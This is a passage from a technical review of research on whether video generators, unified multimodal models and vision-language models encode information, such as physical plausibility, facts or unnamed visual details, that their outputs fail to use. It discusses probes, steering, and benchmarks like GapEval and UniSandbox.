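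The objection is weaker against the study of hidden facts, because Gekhman and colleagues tested the probe on different facts from those used to train it. Labelled examples about other vehicles can teach a probe what a correct answer looks like in the activations, but the information about who makes the Volvo B58 had to come from the model. The labels may still explain part of the 40% gap, because the model received no comparable training for the "True" question.

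The objection does not apply to the grid experiments, because neither measure of fit uses a trained probe. Listing coordinates in the prompt improved the models' answers without changing their weights.

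## Information that image and video models encode but do not draw on

Video generators can make clips that look like film footage but show impossible events, such as a cup vanishing behind a box. Such a model may have no information about which events are possible, or its activations may separate possible events from impossible ones even though its videos don't reflect the difference. In 2026 several groups tried to find out which by examining generators as they processed existing videos.

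### Running a video generator backwards

A generator normally starts from noise, so its activations describe a video it is generating itself. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) ran three open models (WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B) in reverse to see how generators represent clips they did not generate.

These models work on a compressed video, a list of numbers $Z$ that a separate network can turn back into frames. The generator predicts a velocity $v$, which specifies how $Z$ should change as noise at $t = 0$ becomes a video at $t = 1$:

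$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = v(Z, t)$$

Generating a video means taking many small steps along this velocity. The reverse run starts from a finished clip and subtracts the steps:

$$Z_{t - \Delta t} \approx Z_t - \Delta t\; v(Z_t, t)$$

The result is approximate, because an exact reversal would need the velocity at the earlier point, which is still unknown. Suppose $Z$ is a single number and its velocity always equals its current value. Starting at 1, going forwards and then back gives 0.56 with two steps each way, 0.95 with 20 and 0.99 with 100. Esmati and colleagues used 100 steps.

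They describe this as inverting the sampling process, which differs from inverting the data-generating process. The reverse run recovers the noise from which the generator would have produced this clip, but not the mass or speed of anything in it.

Esmati and colleagues recorded the activations of every layer during the reverse run and trained linear probes on them to tell possible clips from impossible ones. The clips came from two tests, IntPhys and InfLevel, which pair each ordinary event with an impossible version, such as an object that changes shape while hidden. Probes trained on WAN's activations from halfway through the run classified 81.27% of clips correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of probe reached 71.36% on V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that learns by prediction.

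Probes on the compressed clips did no better than chance. The paper concludes that the physical signal is absent from the input and emerges inside the generator. "Absent" is too strong, since the compressed numbers are enough to rebuild the clip, including the impossible event. But the generator does put the information into a form that a linear probe can read, although it was not trained to do so.

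On IntPhys 2, a harder test with realistic scenes and moving cameras, accuracy was only about 55% to 68% for both the generators and the encoders. So for more lifelike scenes, much of the information may be missing, or at least not readable by a linear probe.

To find out which layers matter for generation, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the model made a video. They then ran the result backwards through the model and scored it with the probe. In WAN, noise in the first nine layers did the most damage, although the probe worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers. They suggest that the model establishes physical structure early and that this structure becomes readable later. But noise in an early layer disturbs everything the later layers compute, so this pattern could arise even if the early layers did nothing specific to physics. The study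 did not test whether pushing the activations towards "possible" improved the videos.

According to the paper's subtitle, video models "know more than they show". The probes test only what the models encode. The evidence that such models break physical laws when generating video comes from other evaluations, which used different scenes.

### Choosing and steering by the signal

If a generator's internal signals carry usable information about physics, someone should be able to make better videos with them. Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026), in *Proprio*, tried this with a signal that needs no probe and no labels. They take a finished video $z_0$, mix it with noise $\epsilon$, and measure how badly the generator predicts the direction between the two:

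$$\ell_t = \big\| \hat v(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z_0) \big\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy video and $c$ is the prompt. This is the generator's training error, so it should be low for videos that resemble the training data. The full method averages it over several noise levels and can give more weight to the moving parts of the picture.

As a check, Hassan and colleagues compared 45 real clips with physically wrong videos of similar scenes made by the generator Turbo Wan2.2. The generator's error was lower for the real clip in 37 pairs, or 82.2%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. The researchers had picked the failures by hand and had sometimes prompted for impossible behaviour. Real and generated clips also differ in ways other than physics, such as fine texture. The researchers offer the result only as a diagnostic.

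Their main experiments used the error in two ways. One was to generate 16 videos and keep the one with the lowest error. The other was to adjust the starting noise, with the generator's weights fixed, to lower the finished video's error.

Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, took several thousand generated videos that people had rated for physical common sense, added noise to them and ran a single denoising step of CogVideoX-2B. A linear probe ranked a plausible video above an implausible one up to 64% of the time from the model's activations, compared with 54% from the noisy input alone. The videos came from seven generators of varying quality, and separate probes trained on each generator's videos all beat chance, with scores from 53% to 71%. This suggests that the first probe was not relying only on differences in quality between the generators.

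They then trained a small network, a *verifier*, to score half-finished videos from these activations. They can use the scores to drop the weaker of four candidates early, and to steer generation by nudging a noisy video toward a higher score.

| Signal and method | Generator | Physics score without it | Physics score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues: keep the best of 16 | Turbo Wan2.2 | 31.3 (random choice) | 35.1 |
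| Hassan and colleagues: adjust the starting noise | Turbo Wan2.2 | 32.2 | 35.8 |
| Hassan and colleagues: select from 8, then adjust | Turbo Wan2.2 | 32.2 | 37.5 |
| Tang and colleagues: select from 4 | CogVideoX-2B | 49.0 (random choice) | 51.5 |
| Tang and colleagues: select from 4 | CogVideoX-5B | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Tang and colleagues: select and steer | CogVideoX-5B | 36.3 | 49.6 |
| Tang and colleagues: select from 4 | Wan 2.1-14B | 56.9 | 61.2 |
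| Tang and colleagues: select and steer | Wan 2.1-14B | 56.9 | 60.6 |

The two groups used different tests, Physics-IQ and PhyGenBench, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. Most of these changes are modest. For CogVideoX-2B, Tang and colleagues also list a much lower starting score of 37.0, taken from the benchmark's original paper. They attribute most of the rise from that score to sampling several videos, but a difference in set-up is a likelier cause, because a video picked at random from four is no better, on average, than a single video. The verifier contributed the last 2.5 points.

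The large gain from steering CogVideoX-5B is the most impressive result, but it did not carry over to Wan, where an automated judge rated steered and ordinary videos as tied for 157 of 160 prompts. Steering each model in a random direction would be a useful comparison.

With the other method, Hassan and colleagues' volunteers found the adjusted video more plausible than the original in 66.7% of comparisons. But some of the gain came with less faithfulness to the prompt. A video can avoid physical mistakes by leaving out the difficult action, for example. In one setting on another benchmark, the share of physically sensible videos rose from 67.2% to 73.3%, while the share that were both physically sensible and faithful to the prompt fell from 55.0% to 51.1%.

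### Judging a video and making one

Selecting the best of several videos can improve results even if the generator uses all the information it has at every step, because judging a video is easier than making one. Better results from selection therefore don't show that the generator was ignoring information. Suppose a video contains 20 events, and each has an independent 5% chance of being spoiled by small random sampling errors. The whole video is then right only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. Someone who makes four videos has an 83% chance of getting at least one that is right, and can select it if they can recognise it.

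When a probe detects an impossible event in a clip, the event is already there, and traces of it remain in the noisy versions of the clip. A generator starting a new video has no such event to detect. It has to avoid producing one, and being able to detect a mistake in a finished clip may not help much with that.

Steering is a better test than selection because it changes the video while the generator is making it. Adjusting the starting noise is also informative. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the generator could already produce the more plausible videos, just as the diffusion model could produce small blue circles before it could draw them on request. But both methods rely on an outside procedure to judge and correct the generator. A more direct test would keep the output the same and change only the model's access to the information, which is possible with models that handle both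 text and images.

### The same question in words and in pictures

*Unified multimodal models* can both answer questions about images and draw images. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a benchmark that compares the two skills using 646 questions, each of which a model can answer in text or with a picture. A question about a photograph might be "Who is he?" in one version and a request to draw him in the other. In a counting question, the photograph shows three ducks and two birds, and the model has to swap the numbers.

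The paper describes tests of nine unified models, though it reports results for eleven. Most did better in text than in pictures. On questions of world knowledge, the open model BAGEL was right 88.2% of the time in text and 58.5% of the time in pictures, and it got both versions right for 52.2% of the questions. If success in the two forms were independent, it would have got both right for $0.882 \times 0.585 = 51.6\%$ of them, so a correct answer in text was almost no help in predicting whether BAGEL would draw the right thing. The gap between text and pictures was much smaller for some models, such as UniWorld-V1, which scored about 93% in both forms on the same questions.

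Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on about 100 items, some of them deliberately false, such as a rice cooker in place of a microwave oven. Training a model to give the new answers in text hardly changed its drawings, and vice versa. Show-o's text accuracy levelled off at about 80% after a few thousand training steps. Its drawing accuracy took far longer to approach that level, which supports the view that drawing is the harder task.

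In *GIR-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast with 300 animals, plants and places. The models they tested nearly always recognised these in photographs but drew them poorly from indirect descriptions, such as one that identifies New York's *Charging Bull* by its sculptor and date. BAGEL scored 0.937 for recognition and 0.295 for drawing, but the gap is hard to interpret because the first score is an accuracy and the second measures how closely the drawing resembles reference photographs. The rise in BAGEL's drawing score to 0.341 when it reasoned in writing first is more informative, because both drawing scores use the same scale.

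### A flower for Mother's Day

A model may fail to draw "a flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day" for several reasons. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this prompt to introduce three of them. The model may not have learned that people give carnations. It may have the relevant facts but not work out the answer. Or its text side may produce the answer "carnation" but its drawing side may not use it. A fourth possible reason is that the model cannot draw carnations at all.

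Asking in three ways narrows this down:

| "Which flower do people commonly give on Mother's Day?" | "Draw a carnation" | "Draw a flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day" | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missing knowledge or failed reasoning |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Cannot draw carnations |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Failed transfer |

A familiar example can be a weak test because captions in the training data may already link Mother's Day to pictures of carnations, so a model could draw the right flower without any help from its text side. Niu and colleagues therefore built UniSandbox, a set of artificial tasks. Some require a calculation or a made-up code. Others depend on invented people, such as Kaelorix, a blond child who likes strawberries and sunflowers. The researchers taught these facts to the text side of each model, checked in text that it had learned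 them, and then asked for pictures.

The four models they tested almost always failed when they drew at once. BAGEL did far better when it first reasoned in words:

| Task | Example | Drawing at once | Reasoning in words first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calculation | Draw 3 − 2 erasers | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Three calculations | | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| One-step code | If A means cat and B means dog, draw A | 0.00 | 0.75 |
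| Three-step code | | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| From a name to a fact | Draw Kaelorix's favourite fruit | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| From facts to a person | Draw the character who likes strawberries and sunflowers | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The zero scores overstate how badly the models did. Each code came with two requests, one for each animal, and a model got credit only if it got both right, so a model that always drew the cat scored zero despite getting half the requests right.

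The comparison between the last two columns answers the objection about judging and making. BAGEL has to produce the same picture in both cases, and it evidently can draw one eraser or a strawberry. The difference is that the drawing process now has the words "one eraser" as input. For the harder codes, writing may also have helped BAGEL find the answer, as it helps ordinary language models. That explanation is less convincing for 3 − 2, or for a single fact that the text side had just learned.

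Niu and colleagues link the low score in the last row to the *reversal curse*, in which language models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". It may also explain part of the GapEval result, since learning to caption a picture "rice cooker" trains a model to go from picture to word, while drawing one requires going from word to picture. But it can't explain the case of Kaelorix's fruit, where training and test both go from the name to the fact.

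Training can partly remove the need for written reasoning. The researchers had BAGEL reason in writing before drawing, kept the pictures that BAGEL itself judged correct, and fine-tuned it on the requests and those pictures without the reasoning. Its score for drawing without reasoning first rose from 0.07 to 0.29 on single calculations. On one-step codes, it rose from zero to 0.64 when training moved gradually from easy codes to hard ones. When training used only the hard codes, BAGEL tended to draw the same object every time.

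### Two models and the link between them

Some unified systems use one network to interpret inputs and answer questions, and another to generate images. Qwen-Image passes the last activations of a language model to a diffusion model, which generates the picture. UniWorld-V1 and UniPic2 use a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate model, to understand images. Saying that "the model" encodes the carnation but doesn't use it is misleading for such systems, because the information may never reach the network that generates the picture.

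More closely integrated models did not do better on the invented people, which counts against the idea that a wider link to the drawing part is enough. All the scores are low, though, so the ranking may not mean much. BAGEL answers and draws within one transformer, yet it scored 0.06 overall when it drew immediately. Janus-Pro, which produces both text and pictures token by token, scored 0.04. Blip3o scored highest of the four models, at 0.16, although everything passes to its drawing part through a small set of extra tokens called queries. Niu and colleagues decoded these queries for a request to draw Kaelorix's favourite fruit. Words for the character, such as "kid", became probable in the middle queries and words for strawberries in the last ones, as if the link itself carried out a few steps of the lookup.

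The objection still affects how to interpret the failures. Even a single transformer can keep the two skills separate if training never rewards connecting them. An image generator that can't look up who likes strawberries may still have recovered the shape and colour of a strawberry. The UniSandbox results are therefore good evidence that these systems fail to share knowledge between their parts, but much weaker evidence about whether the part that draws has inverted the process behind its pictures.

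### Detail that the answering side misses

Information can also be present in one part of a model but unavailable to another. Many unified models have two image encoders, one that emphasises meaning, for answering questions, and one that preserves detail, for generating images. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two encodings in six models, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one object, one attribute, the number of objects or a spatial relation.

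A code might respond to such an edit only because pixels changed. So for each edit, the researchers made a control picture in which the same region changes by the same amount on average, but without the new meaning. Their measure compares the two responses:

$$C = \log \frac{\text{change in the code after the edit}}{\text{change in the code after the control}}$$

Suppose the drawing code changes by 0.20 after the edit and by 0.05 after the control, while the answering code changes by 0.045 and 0.03. The ratios are 4 and 1.5, so $C$ is 1.39 for drawing and 0.41 for answering. In the real data, the drawing code had the higher average in all 24 combinations of model and type of edit, and scrambling the layout of the pictures reduced its advantage every time.

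The drawing code's sensitivity is expected, because the code has to contain enough detail to rebuild the picture. It doesn't show that the generator has organised that detail into concepts, since even a copy of the pixels would contain it. The more useful result is that the answering side could use the detail. Ru and colleagues compressed the drawing code into 256 tokens and trained three models to use them when answering. On VStar-Bench, a test of small visual details, BAGEL's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 39.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 47.1% with fine-tuning that included the extra tokens. Fine-tuning with the extra tokens did better than ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 combinations of model and test. Some of that gain may come from the added network that reads the tokens, which gave the model more capacity as well as more information.

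### Details without a name

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, may also fail to use visual detail that has already reached its language part. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed such models two pictures, marked a point in the first, and asked which of four points in the second matched it. Some points have common names, such as the pedal of a bicycle, while others don't, such as the place where two tubes of its frame meet. The researchers repeated the test with whole shapes, either stars and circles or random squiggles, and with the faces of celebrities and of invented people.

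They also compared the activations for the marked items directly and chose the most similar pair. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing gives 25%:

| Items to match | Best accuracy of the model's answers | Accuracy from comparing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with names | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Parts without names | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% |
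| Celebrities | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Invented people | 65.7% | 74.1% |

Comparing activations involves no training on labels, so it lacks one advantage that probes usually have. It still has two others, because the researchers specified exactly where to compare activations and reported the layer that worked best. But these advantages apply with or without names, so they don't easily explain why the gap was wider for unnamed parts and squiggles. For faces, the gap was nearly the same in this model, at 7.6 and 8.4 points.

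Shahgir and colleagues argue that the models turn a visual problem into a verbal one whenever they can. If both pictures contain a "pedal", the model only has to match the words. The effects of written reasoning fit this account. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points on named parts and 7.6 on unnamed ones, but lowered it from 57.1% to 37.7% on squiggles, because the model made up descriptions that led to wrong answers. Shahgir and colleagues also decoded the activations for the shapes into words at successive layers. The words for a star went from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star", but the words for squiggles never settled on anything that distinguished one squiggle from another.

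The strongest support comes from teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes, which substantially improved their matching. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better, although the decoded words then distinguished the shapes less well than after training on names. So the models can learn to compare such details without first putting them into words, but their usual training seems to leave them dependent on names.
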